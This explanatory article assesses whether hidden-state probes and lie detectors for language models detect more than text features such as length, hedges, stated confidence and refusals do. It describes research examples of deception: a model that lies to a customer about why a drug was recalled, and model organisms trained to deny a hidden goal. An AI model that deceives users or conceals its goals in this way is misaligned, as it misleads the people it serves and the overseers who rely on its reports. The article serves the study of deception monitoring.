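# How much of what lie detectors and uncertainty probes find is already visible in the output text

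## What do these detectors read, and when is the same signal visible in the text?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time, computing a long series of internal numbers to choose each piece. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from some of those numbers. In the 2010s researchers used probes mostly to look for grammar. Since about 2022 they have also used probes to judge whether a model's output deserves trust. An uncertainty probe predicts whether an answer is wrong, a lie detector predicts whether the model has stated something it holds to be false, and other probes flag harmful content.

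A reader can often make the same predictions as these detectors from the text alone. A wrong answer may ramble or break off, and a lie may contradict a document a few lines earlier. In such cases, even a probe that scores well detects nothing that a simpler text filter would miss. Whether the probe was worth building depends on how it compares with the filter, and that comparison is easy to get wrong.

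### From text to hidden states and back to words

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. At each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, so by the middle of the stack the vector at the end of "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" can reflect the whole sentence. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a 20-token sentence produces about 2.6 million numbers.

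After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, either the most likely one or one sampled from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability, and the difference between two logits, such as those for YES and NO, is the logit margin. Neither appears in the text, so someone who reads "YES" cannot tell whether the model gave that word a probability of 51% or 99%.

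### How researchers train a probe

A researcher starts with texts that have known labels, for instance 1,000 answers marked 1 if wrong and 0 if right. She runs each one through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer and token, often the last token. Then she fits a logistic regression:

p = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ holds one weight for each number in *h*, θ·h is the sum of each number times its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means finding the θ and *b* that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the labelled examples, where *y* is the label. This average rises sharply when the probe gives the wrong label a probability near 1. Fitting usually also includes a penalty on large weights, because a probe with 4,096 weights can easily memorise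 1,000 examples. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's hidden state lies.

The test data should differ meaningfully from the training data. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) trained probes on 29 logical structures and tested them on the thirtieth, repeating this until they had tested on each structure once. Probes can also be nonlinear. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network, and in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer that takes in six layers and many tokens at once. A researcher can also write an answer beforehand and feed it through the model under study instead of having the model generate it, which is called teacher forcing. Hollinsworth and colleagues supplied almost all their training transcripts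 this way.

The modern work on uncertainty goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues asked models for the probability that a proposed answer was true, and also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on the hidden states for 6,084 true and false statements, always testing it on a topic absent from training.

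Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, dispensed with labels. They fed in each question twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once "No" (x⁻), and searched for the θ and *b* that minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. *Still no lie detector for language models* later tested both this method and Azaria and Mitchell's, and reported that they fail to generalise "in very basic ways".

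### Levels of access

Detectors differ in what they take as input. The table below lists the levels of access from easiest to hardest to obtain. In the table, "chain of thought" means the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a "judge model" is a separate language model that rates a text.

| Level | What the detector receives | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The prompt, before any answer exists | An estimate of difficulty from the prompt's length |
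| Answer only | The answer without its question | A count of words, hedges and unfinished sentences |
| Transcript without reasoning | Questions, answers and actions | A judge model that rates an agent's actions |
| Transcript with reasoning | The same, plus the chain of thought | A judge model that looks for a stated plan |
| Output probabilities | The tested model's probability for each token | The log-probability of the answer, or a logit margin |
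| Hidden states | The vectors inside the tested model | A probe |

Any detector from the top four rows is a text-only baseline. Output probabilities are neither clearly black-box nor clearly white-box, so papers that use only those two labels have to choose one. In a July 2026 lie-detection contest described by the research group EleutherAI, reading the suspect model's output probabilities counted as white-box, while reading the judge model's counted as black-box. Black-box entrants could also ask the suspect model further questions, which is impossible with only a transcript. Results labelled "black-box" in two different papers may therefore rely on quite different access to the model.

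Follow-up questions make the rows even harder to separate. Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the log-probabilities of a reply that admits lying and one that denies it. This baseline doesn't use hidden states, but it requires running the model to get output probabilities.

### Scoring a detector

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic) is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, a detector meant to give wrong answers high scores might give three wrong answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the detector ranks every pair correctly except the wrong answer at 0.4 and the right answer at 0.6.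 Its AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but acting on a score requires one. Balanced accuracy measures how well a particular threshold works by averaging the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector above flags two of the three wrong answers and passes two of the three right ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. At 0.35 it would reach 0.83. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. If 90% of answers are right, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

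If all six scores are divided by ten, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but no score reaches 0.5, so balanced accuracy at that threshold falls to chance. Real detectors can also show a gap between the two measures. The judge-model baseline in the contest that EleutherAI entered had a mean AUROC of 0.961 on one dataset and a balanced accuracy of 0.821 on the same data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC because a badly placed threshold would otherwise hide a good ranking. That choice is sensible for research, but AUROC overstates the performance of a detector that has to work on new data with a threshold fixed in advance.

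### Why "visible" depends on the reader

A model's weights and the text it is given determine its hidden states, so anyone with both and enough computing time could reproduce those states, run the probe and get its exact score. In what sense, then, can a probe find something that is not visible in the text?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) states this difficulty as a theorem about BERT, an earlier language model. The mutual information I(T; S) measures how much knowing a sentence S reduces uncertainty about a label T, such as a word's part of speech. Processing data can never add mutual information, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)), where BERT(S) is the set of vectors BERT computes from the sentence. If no two sentences yield the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so the two quantities are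 equal. BERT's vectors together then hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A single hidden state may hold less but never more, so by this measure a probe could never beat a text reader.

The theorem is correct, but mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing would break the code. In practice nobody can use them until somebody decrypts them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors, the ones a given reader is able to use:

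I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in the family V can achieve when it sees X, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true label. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average surprise with no input. Suppose half the answers in a dataset are wrong. With no input, the best forecast is 50:50, and the surprise is 1 bit per answer. If the best logistic regression on word counts lowers this to 0.9 bits, the word counts hold 0.1 bits of usable information for logistic regression. If the best one on hidden states lowers it to 0.3 bits, the hidden states hold 0.7 bits.

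When V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. For any smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, and a language model's layers do this kind of work on a text. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that features computed this way add no new information and only make existing information easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can also hold a great deal of information about a label in a form that a simple predictor cannot use, so a linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent.

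Whether a falsehood is visible in the text therefore depends on who or what reads it. A word counter cannot detect the error in the earlier sentence about hydrogen, because the true version has the same length and form. A text classifier trained on statements about cities and animals may do little better. A judge model that has learned some chemistry will flag the error, because hydrogen's atomic number is 1. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiments, a classifier on BERT's representation of each sentence averaged 54% accuracy, near the 50% expected from guessing, while one on the best hidden layer of the language model OPT-6.7b averaged 71%. This is good evidence that OPT's hidden states are more useful than BERT's for this purpose, but much weaker evidence that the falsehoods were hidden, since anyone with a reference book could have found them in the text.

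A strong judge model is an awkward baseline for what is visible in the text, because it has hidden states of its own and repeats much of the tested model's computation when it reads a transcript. As judges improve, they can find more in the same transcripts.

### Added value

For someone who can already read the text, the useful quantity is how much better the detector gets when hidden states join what it already has:

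added value = score(text + hidden states) − score(text)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues formalized this in *Conditional probing* (2021). They train one probe on the baseline's features alone and another on those features joined to the hidden state *h*, then subtract the second probe's score from the first's. If the score is log loss, the difference estimates H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h), the usable information that *h* holds about the label Y beyond the baseline B. When the baseline is a judge model, its rating can serve as the feature.

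A probe can score highly just by detecting something already visible in the text. If every wrong answer in a dataset is long and every right one is short, a probe that picks up length will score 1.0, but it adds nothing because measuring the length of the answers directly would score the same.

Subtracting the text detector's score from the probe's is a common but misleading shortcut for measuring what the probe adds. Suppose a dataset has 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, of which 50 ramble and 50 give a false date in a crisp sentence. A length counter flags only the 50 rambling answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A probe flags only the 50 false dates and also gets 0.75. The difference between their scores is zero, but together they catch every wrong answer, for a balanced accuracy of 1.0, so the probe's added value is 0.25. If the probe had flagged the same 50 rambling answers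 as the length counter, the difference would still be zero, but the probe would have added nothing.

Hewitt and colleagues found a mild version of this in ELMo, a 2018 language model with a word-level input layer and two layers above it. They first scored each layer separately and subtracted the input layer's score, which gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. When they gave both probes the input layer as well, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the upper layer's apparent deficit was therefore lost information about word identity, which the input layer already supplied.

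One score can also blend several cues. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model whether conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half the conclusions had a single altered detail, and a probe on the model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.962. With the premises deleted from the input, a probe still reached 0.817, so most of the original score was available without checking the logic. Many altered conclusions were implausible on their face. The score without premises dropped close to chance (0.592, against 0.915 with premises) only when the alteration swapped the roles in a sentence and kept its words.

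Added value depends on the baseline, so a weak text detector makes any probe look valuable. It also takes a lot of data to estimate. When Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with simple word vectors, they got negative gains in six of eleven languages. Negative gains are impossible under their theory, and they attribute them to the difficulty of fitting probes on finite training sets. An added value of a point or two from a few hundred examples could easily be noise.

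### What counts as a lie

We can check an uncertainty probe against whether the answer is right, but a lie detector has to compare a statement with what the model believes. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is mistaken but honest. Hopkins and colleagues call a response a lie when it is false and the model knows it is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a slightly wider notion, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. Azaria and Mitchell's title refers to lying, but they labelled statements as true or false, so their results cannot separate lies from errors.

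"Belief" here is a working term. Hollinsworth and colleagues say a model believes something if any of three conditions holds: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model states it reliably once any pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model's training required it to absorb the fact. To establish what a model believed, Hopkins and colleagues asked a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure such as a role or a threat, and kept the answers that conflicted. They then had GPT-5 review these candidates with full information. The review changed about a quarter of the labels, even though the labeling was careful by the standards of the field.

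What a reader can find in the text depends on where the evidence for the model's belief is. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' scenarios, the model's instructions describe a drug recall over possible contamination and tell it to talk about packaging instead. A customer asks why the recall happened, and the model answers that a packaging defect triggered it. This is a contextual falsehood by Hollinsworth and colleagues' criteria, because the transcript contains the fact that the answer contradicts. A judge model that sees the whole transcript therefore has the information it needs to detect the falsehood.

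A model's false statement about itself is a lie only because of something about the model that the transcript does not show. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two model organisms (models deliberately trained to show a behaviour) about the same hidden goal. Both denied having it, but one denial was true and the other was a lie. With the reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure, so a reader without the weights could only guess which model had lied. Pimentel's theorem does not solve this problem, because it holds for one fixed model and these two models have different weights.

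The line between the two kinds depends on what the reader can see. Hollinsworth and colleagues count the chain of thought as part of the context, so a denial that looks introspective from the transcript alone can become contextual once the reader sees reasoning that states the goal. Well-known facts fall between the two kinds. A transcript may not state the atomic number of hydrogen, but a judge can safely assume that a competent model has learned it, and can use its own knowledge in place of the suspect's.

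Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that anyone can yet assign such labels with confidence. They care most about strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and much of what researchers label as lying may not meet that definition. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model playing a deceptive role may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case an answer that contradicts its earlier one is sincere. Researchers who target knowing falsehoods don't have to establish intent, but they still have to establish what the model believes.

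Model organisms do not settle the question either. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that existing ones often fail the basic requirement that the model verifiably believe the opposite of what it says. If training teaches a model to deny having a goal without making it believe it has one, the denial is honest, and a detector that correctly does not flag it is scored as missing a lie.

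## Which visible features of an answer predict that it is wrong?

Most of the evidence on surface features concerns wrong answers, which are easier to label than lies. A short script can measure these features: an answer's length, its stated confidence, how often it uses hedges like "maybe", and whether it is a refusal, a name or a number. Researchers have studied length the most. Length often predicts wrong answers well, but its score drops sharply when the questions change.

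### Length of short factual answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares answer length with several published error detectors on questions that can be answered in a few words. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from the public datasets NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. Each model gave one main answer per question and ten more with extra randomness. GPT-4o-mini judged the main answers by their meaning, because the usual word-overlap labels had made many detectors look more accurate than they were.

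The detector to beat was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model disagrees with itself when it answers the same question repeatedly. A second model groups the sampled answers by meaning, and the score is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. (Some versions weight each answer by its probability.) If all ten answers name Paris, H is 0. Eight for Paris and two for Lyon give 0.72 bits, and two each for five different cities give 2.32 bits. The calculation uses no hidden states, but it requires ten extra runs of the model, so nobody can do it from a finished transcript.

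Semantic entropy misses any error that the model makes every time. Reasoning seems to make such errors more common. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) turned Qwen3-8B's reasoning on and off without changing the model's weights. Two wrong answers to the same maths problem agreed 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it.

The table shows AUROCs from *The Illusion of Progress*, averaged over the three question sets.

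| Detector | Answers needed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of the main answer | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of length (standard deviation) | 10 | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The paper says that simple length measures "rival or exceed" detectors like semantic entropy. "Rival" is fair, since the best length measure on each model averages within about 0.02 of semantic entropy, but none beats it on average on either model. Mean length wins narrowly on one of the six combinations of model and question set and ties on another. The best measure on Llama, the spread of lengths, is the worst on Mistral, so a user would not know in advance which to pick. The mean and the spread also need ten samples, so they save little compute. The length of a single answer takes almost no compute to measure, but it trails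 semantic entropy by 0.10 on Llama and 0.04 on Mistral.

Even these numbers are hard to interpret, because the paper counts refusals as errors. A refusal usually takes a full sentence where a right answer takes a word or two, so length may predict errors partly because it identifies refusals, which a reader can see anyway. The paper proposes other reasons why wrong answers are longer: a model that is making something up adds context to keep its answer coherent, and an early mistake leads to more mistakes. Both are plausible, but the AUROCs cannot separate their effects from the effect of refusals.

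Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, report weaker results for length. They kept the answers and detectors the same and changed only the method of labelling. Length looked competitive under word-overlap labels but came last under labels from a judge model. Word-overlap scores tend to fall as an answer gets longer, so they mark some long right answers as wrong, and a detector based on length gets credit for predicting those labelling mistakes. These results conflict only partly with *The Illusion of Progress*, where the length of a single answer also comes last on Llama among the detectors in the same comparison and does better only on Mistral.

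The scores of some more elaborate detectors also correlate with length. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of repeated answers vary, and *The Illusion of Progress* reports that its correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. For semantic entropy, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.63. The results give little sign that EigenScore carries information that length lacks, although it could. On Mistral it scored 0.694, lower than mean length did, and on Llama it scored 0.747, just lower than the spread of lengths did.

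### Length of medical reports

A longer answer makes more claims and so has more chances to be wrong. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) gave 856 chest X-rays to six vision-language models and asked three types of question about each. A keyword matcher marked an output as wrong if it invented a finding or missed a real one. Wrong outputs averaged 1,297 characters and the rest 402. A logistic regression on length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised it only to 0.858.

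Much of the 0.843 probably comes from mixing question types. When Wang and Li asked for a differential diagnosis, the five models that write free text averaged 1,876 characters per answer, and each was wrong at least 96% of the time. When they asked whether a particular finding was present, the same models averaged 299 characters and were wrong between 21% and 65% of the time. Length can therefore predict errors across the mixture just because it differs by question type. Within one question type, length scored 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for the targeted questions, which is slightly worse than guessing.

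Wang and Li report an AUROC of 0.782 for raw length across all outputs, but the headline figure for a logistic regression on length alone is 0.843. The two should be about the same, because a logistic regression on one feature cannot change the ranking, so they presumably come from different subsets of the data. Either way, the 0.843 is for a particular mix of questions, and length would not help a hospital that asked only targeted questions to identify wrong answers.

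### Length of reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and its length varies much more than the length of a short factual answer. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models on ten datasets. For OpenThinker2-32B, the length of the reasoning predicted whether an answer was wrong with an average AUROC of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.810 on TriviaQA. Length was a much weaker signal in the ordinary models that the reasoning models were trained from, and Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training creates the signal.

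Devic and colleagues also tested two less interesting explanations for the link between length and error. The first was that hard problems might need more steps and cause more errors. But length still predicted errors better than chance when they compared only maths problems that GPT-4o rated as similarly difficult. The second was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that divides the reward or penalty for each answer by its length. A longer wrong answer is then penalised less per token, which could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without that division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with it and to 0.591 without it. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the division, though the gain of about 0.03 is small in both cases.

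Althoubi disagrees about the role of reasoning training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, length scored between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models. The mean was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, and length scored highest on Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the signal, and reports that the prediction failed.

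The proposed explanation for the conflicting results is answer format. In Althoubi's data, length scored 0.757 to 0.965 where the model had to write its own answer and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. This explanation is reasonable, but all the open-ended sets were mathematics and the multiple-choice sets were mostly other subjects, so the difference could come from subject instead. Devic and colleagues' results do not split neatly by format either. With OpenThinker2, length scored 0.746 on NonambigQA, where answers are free text, and 0.795 on MedQA, which is multiple choice. A wide range of difficulty may matter more than format, because length predicts errors more easily when a test set mixes easy problems with very hard ones, whatever training the model had.

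Length also transfers badly. When Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks, the AUROC for length fell in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. In six of them it fell more than for any other signal in the study, including a probe and the agreement between samples. The AUROC for the log-probability of the whole output rose in six of the eight. Devic and colleagues found that length and stated confidence both predict errors less well on the hardest questions, where most answers are wrong.

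In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how much other detectors depend on length. They ran three recent reasoning models on four benchmarks, sorted the outputs into ten bins by token count, and averaged the AUROCs from each bin. The AUROC of length alone fell from 0.686 without binning to 0.524 with it, as expected, since outputs in the same bin have similar lengths. Semantic entropy fell only from 0.678 to 0.660. TokUR, which slightly changes the model's weights and measures how its token probabilities react, fell from 0.696, the highest of the three, to 0.602.

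The binned scores show that length and semantic entropy mostly catch different errors, though the two looked interchangeable before the correction. Using them together should therefore work better than using either alone. The uncorrected scores are still the relevant ones for someone who just wants to catch wrong answers, because length does help predict errors. The binned scores are useful for deciding whether a detector that takes more compute is worth adding to a length counter.

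Comparing attempts at the same problem is a stricter control than binning. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, made this comparison for reasoning models and people. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, people's successful attempts took longer than their failed ones at the same puzzle, while the models' failed attempts were longer. On Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems, whether the models' failed attempts were longer depended on how Wang set up the regression, and each model made only five to eight errors, too few to settle the question.

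### Hedging and self-correction

Hedges in a final answer are informative but too rare to catch many errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models and coded the models' unprompted hedges. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time. If hedging is treated as a yes-or-no feature, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the first two rates, or 0.57. Sadi and colleagues used a three-level scale and got 0.56.

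The models did not hedge much more when they had to guess what the question meant. Sadi and colleagues asked each question a second time with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong in 52% of cases, up from 39% for the full questions. They hedged 27% of these wrong answers, compared with 22% for the full questions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

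When a model states how certain it is, its wording can be a fairly accurate guide to whether the answer is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups answers that models gave from their own knowledge by the certainty they expressed. Qwen was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 41.7% when it wrote that something was likely, and 28.3% when it wrote that it was unsure. But 67% of its answers had no such wording, and 58.7% of those were right. Llama left out such wording in only 29% of its answers, so a detector that relies on it may work on one model but apply to far fewer answers from another.

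Reasoning contains far more hedges than final answers do. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) finds that words such as "guess", "stuck" and "hard" in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predict wrong answers. Models hedge in different ways, so a fixed word list misses some of the signal. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) therefore asks several language models for words that express doubt and words that express checking, keeps the ones they agree on, and extends both lists with phrases from the tested model's own reasoning. Its score compares the amount of doubt with the amount of checking. In its tests across seven models and three benchmarks, reasoning with no hedges led to a right answer 96% of the time.

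The presence of hedges is less informative than their absence. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) covers 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and finds that reasoning training makes models acknowledge uncertainty three to seven times as often, but that these acknowledgements have only a weak or negative association with right answers. A model that has learned to write "wait, maybe" routinely will also write it before reaching right answers.

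Hedge counts are also confounded by length, because longer reasoning has room for more hedges. Althoubi counted words like "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 and got an AUROC of 0.807. Subtracting the number of hedges predicted from length alone lowered the AUROC to 0.474. Hedges per word did better, at 0.611, but these results suggest that a hedge counter mostly detects length.

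Devic and colleagues explain the same correlation the other way round. They found that "forking" tokens, the points where a model is most unsure what to write next, often include "maybe" and "perhaps". In their view, reasoning gets longer because the model reaches many such forks. For OpenThinker2, the count of the top 50 forking tokens averaged 0.738, length averaged 0.728 and the sum of both 0.739. Adding length to the token count therefore gained only 0.001, while adding the token count to length gained 0.011. That mildly favours their account on their data, but the two signals overlap so much that counting either one works about equally well in practice. On TriviaQA, counting "maybe" alone scored 0.814, a somewhat optimistic figure because Devic and colleagues picked that word for scoring best on the same data.

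Wang's results suggest that hedging helps slightly to predict errors, even after accounting for length. Failed attempts at the H-ARC puzzles had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than successful ones (p = 0.0007), with the length of the reasoning, the problem and the model held constant. The difference was not significant on Cortes. Self-corrections such as "scratch that" did not predict errors significantly on either task. Repetition did predict errors significantly on Cortes, where the share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in failed attempts. These are average differences, and even a significant one can be a poor way to detect which individual answers are wrong.

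### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. Devic and colleagues asked for confidence in three forms: a phrase such as "highly likely", a number from 0 to 100, and several guesses with a probability for each. The average AUROC of stated confidence was within two or three points of the average for length. They then put both signals on the same scale and added them. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, the sum did better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. Unlike length, stated confidence has to be requested, and it depends on the wording of the request.

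Since AUROC depends only on ranking, a model that gives 99% confidence for right answers and 95% for wrong ones has an AUROC of 1.0, however overconfident it is. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5.

In *HalluCXR*, stated confidence was often very poorly calibrated. Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained an error. When a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence, that number can't rank right answers above wrong ones very well. Gemini 3 Flash was much better calibrated. Training can also make stated confidence worse. When Devic and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559, while the AUROC of length rose.

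### Answer type and format

Refusals are recognisable by their form and contain no right answer, so a detector that recognises them looks good wherever researchers count them as errors. Sadi and colleagues' raters had marked many replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers. After a review, the team moved 247 of 1,420 factual replies into a separate category for refusals and requests for clarification. If those replies had stayed among the errors, hedging would probably have looked like a much better predictor, because a request for clarification often opens with a hedge.

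Truncated answers and answers the grader cannot read can also make length look like a better predictor of error than it is. Reasoning cut off at the token limit is long and usually has no final answer, so if the grader marks it wrong, it adds to the correlation between length and error. Braun and colleagues excluded such outputs. Althoubi marked multiple-choice answers wrong when the grader could not match them to an option, and notes that these answers were longer than average, which inflates the score of length on those benchmarks.

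Even the choice between "yes" and "no" can predict errors. In *HalluCXR*, the right answer to 79% of the targeted questions was yes, but Qwen2-VL usually answered no. It recognised only 20.8% of the findings that were present and correctly rejected 88.8% of those that were absent. These rates imply that about 77% of its "no" answers were wrong, against 13% of its "yes" answers. A detector that flagged every "no" would have an AUROC of about 0.72 without using the X-ray or the model's hidden states. If half the right answers had been yes, the same rule would score about 0.53. Whether an answer is a name, a date or a number can also predict errors. If a model gets most dates wrong and most names right, a script that looks for digits will predict its errors as long as the mix of questions stays the same.

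Multiple choice also limits how well any detector can do, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. A perfect detector would rank every answer the model knows above every wrong one, but it could only toss a coin between a lucky guess and an unlucky one. Althoubi therefore puts the highest possible AUROC at

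K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. If it either had the answer or picked at random, it had the answer to about 18% of the questions, and 53% of its right answers were luck. That luck limits any score for telling its right answers from its wrong ones to 0.735. Real models can often rule out an option or two, so this is a simplification. But the limit applies to probes too, since hidden states contain no information about which random picks were right. Agreement between Gemma's repeated answers scored 0.605, which is poor compared with a perfect 1.0 but considerably better compared with 0.735.

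## How do test sets and labels reward reading the wording?

Researchers score a detector on a set of labelled answers, and either the answers or the labels can give a high score to a detector that does not detect errors. When different people or models wrote the right and the wrong answers, a detector can score well by recognising who wrote each one. When the labels depend on an answer's length, a detector that measures length will match them even where they are wrong.

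Most of the evidence concerns hallucinations. In this literature, a hallucination is a false statement or, when a model works from a document, a statement the document does not support.

### Right and wrong answers by different authors

Several popular test sets come with answers already written. In *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT was instructed to write the wrong answers, while the right ones came from an older dataset of questions about Wikipedia. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example that asks which city two Manhattan towers are in. "New York City" would have been enough, but the wrong answer is a full sentence that repeats both addresses and places the towers in Albany. A detector that flags full sentences would catch this answer without any information about where the towers are.

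Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure how far such differences inflate published scores. They ran 22 detection methods on six test sets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on eleven more models. As a control they used TXTEMB, a similarity score that needs no hidden states:

TXTEMB = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

Here r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref is the reference answer to the same question. The function tfidf turns a text into a vector with one number per word, and the number is large if the word is common in that text and rare elsewhere. The cosine is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attributed a method's score to the wording if its AUROC was within 0.05 of TXTEMB's on a test set.

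The table gives the AUROCs of TXTEMB and two supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Azaria and Mitchell's probe is here a logistic regression on the last token at one layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, is a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers.

| Test set | TXTEMB | Azaria and Mitchell's probe | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
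| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | none | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu class the top four sets as teacher-forced and the last two as live-generated, meaning that the model answers freely and somebody labels the answer afterwards. They conclude that much of the field's progress comes from the way the teacher-forced sets were built. On HaluBench the two probes held up, with a mean AUROC of 0.879 each across the twelve models, while most other methods did far worse. On RAGTruth, they report, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. (Their own table has exceptions: 0.78 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary over ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another probe.)

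TXTEMB is useful as a warning but cannot serve as a detector, because it needs the reference answer, and anyone who has that already knows whether the model is right. As printed, the formula also gives one number per pair of answers, so computing an AUROC from it takes a further step. A deployable text-only baseline would learn from the wording of labelled answers and then score a new answer from its wording alone.

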